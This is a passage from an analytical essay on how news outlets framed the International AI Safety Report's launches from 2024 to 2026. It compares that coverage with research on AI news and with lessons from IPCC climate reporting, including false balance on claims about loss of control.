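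| Link to the summit | Mentioned as coming; one later article tied the findings to decisions at Seoul | Mentioned as coming; absent from four major stories on the outcome in Paris | Mentioned as coming; absent from AFP's story on the New Delhi declaration |
| Voices from outside the report | None in the four main articles | Yann LeCun, in an interview on Sky News | LeCun, in an older remark quoted by TIME |

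The frames changed most across the three launches, partly because the report changed and partly because each launch had different news around it. The report highlighted disagreement in 2024 and convergence in 2026, so a reporter who gave disagreement less space in February 2026 was partly following the text. The 2025 launch came in the same week as the news about DeepSeek, and the Associated Press might have covered it differently in a quieter month.

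The last row of the table hardly changed. Outlets that did their own interviews often went to their country's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, as Information Age did with Bronwyn Fox in Australia. Silicon Republic interviewed Ciarán Seoighe for *‘The stakes are high’*. Eight months earlier, he had formally objected to the interim report's negative tone. He now explained that the focus was on asking "what can go wrong?", and that the answer could guide policymakers when they decided on rules. Such interviews are real reporting and more useful than another reprint, but panel members have the job of promoting the report.

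### How typical was the coverage?

A search of preprints found no study of press coverage of the International AI Safety Report. The nearest comparison is research on AI news in general.

Some research finds that coverage of AI is too enthusiastic. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, conducted by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, in which most of the studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Newer work finds more caution. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American dailies put everyday uses and current effects ahead of speculative futures. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023 found that they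 treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as open.

The balance between present and future risks is a fairer test than tone, because articles about a report on risks will be gloomier than articles about a new phone. The 2026 coverage, which featured deepfakes and AI companions, looks much like what Vicsek and colleagues describe, but the opening of the Associated Press's 2025 article doesn't, since terrorism and AI "running amok" were mostly future risks.

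Vicsek and colleagues also found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Coverage of the report had a similar but milder problem, because nearly everyone who assessed it in print had worked on it.

Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that mention effects of AI, summarise the negative effects and sort them into seven classes of risk. They found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. To check the sorting, they labelled 300 summaries by hand. The model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.76 for its weakest class, the risks from people's interaction with AI.

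| Class of risk | Share of articles, by country |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 25.1% (Israel) to 44.6% (South Africa) |
| Malicious use | 31.1% (United States) to 38.6% (Australia) |
| Safety failures and limitations | Highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.3% overall; highest in Britain (10.8%) |

The class of safety failures includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, and the shares don't separate them. Within this class, strongly right-leaning outlets in the American part of the sample tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while strongly left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails. A related study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covered 27 countries and found that existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. Coverage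 that led with loss of control, such as AFP's headline from Paris, was therefore probably unusual for AI news.

The 2026 headlines about AI companions also look unusual, because emotional dependence on a chatbot would most naturally fall under human-computer interaction, the class with the least coverage in Allaham and colleagues' sample. But that sample ends in October 2024, and companions may have become a much bigger story by February 2026.

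### What carries over from climate news

According to *Disaster, uncertainty, opportunity or risk?*, a study of television coverage, the IPCC's fourth assessment, whose volumes came out between February and May 2007, contributed to a spike in newspaper coverage of climate change, particularly in Europe and North America. Staggered volumes give editors several occasions to return to a subject. Bengio's Key Updates could have done the same in late 2025, but the press mostly ignored them, so separate release dates are evidently not enough to attract coverage.

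Coverage of the IPCC's fifth assessment in British and American newspapers and broadcasts, and on Twitter, differed from volume to volume. It treated the volume on physical science as a political fight, with frames about settled science, uncertain science and ideology. It often presented the volume on the effects of climate change as a story about disaster or security. Coverage of the effects and of ways to limit warming also discussed economics and morality. The AI report puts its evidence on all its subjects in one document, so reporters had to choose between stories that the IPCC's volumes partly separate.

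Frames also varied by outlet. The BBC, for example, used an "uncertain science" frame for the climate assessment. This gives some support to the idea that Computer Weekly's three openings, the first on disagreement and the next two on uncertainty, reflect the publication's habits as well as the three editions themselves.

The best-known lesson from climate news is to avoid false balance, which means giving a fringe position the same space as a well-supported one. A reporter who quotes one scientist who accepts human-caused warming and one who rejects it makes a settled question look open. Reporters can prevent this by saying how strong the evidence is and how many experts accept it.

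Coverage of some of the report's findings did show false balance. The British articles of 2024 reported that experts disagreed about losing control of AI but left out their agreement about existing systems. Although the articles quoted no fringe scientist, this omission also made experts seem more divided than they were.

The remedy fails for future systems. Sky News set LeCun against Bengio. In a climate story, that might have looked like false balance, but both are Turing Award winners and neither position is fringe. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) presents a review by Jascha Bareis and his team of 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found it "highly contested" whether AI could outgrow human control at all, and found many bold claims with little to support them. It is a narrative review, so it depends on the reviewers' reading of the papers and doesn't count how many researchers hold each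 view.

AI news can also make the opposite mistake and present an open question as settled. AFP's headline "International report warns against loss of control over AI" did this, and a reporter trained to avoid false balance might do it more often by leaving out the sceptics. Distinguishing today's systems from future ones would avoid both mistakes, but editors would still have to decide how much space to give each side. The interim report did not give the number of experts who found loss of control likely or the number who found it implausible.
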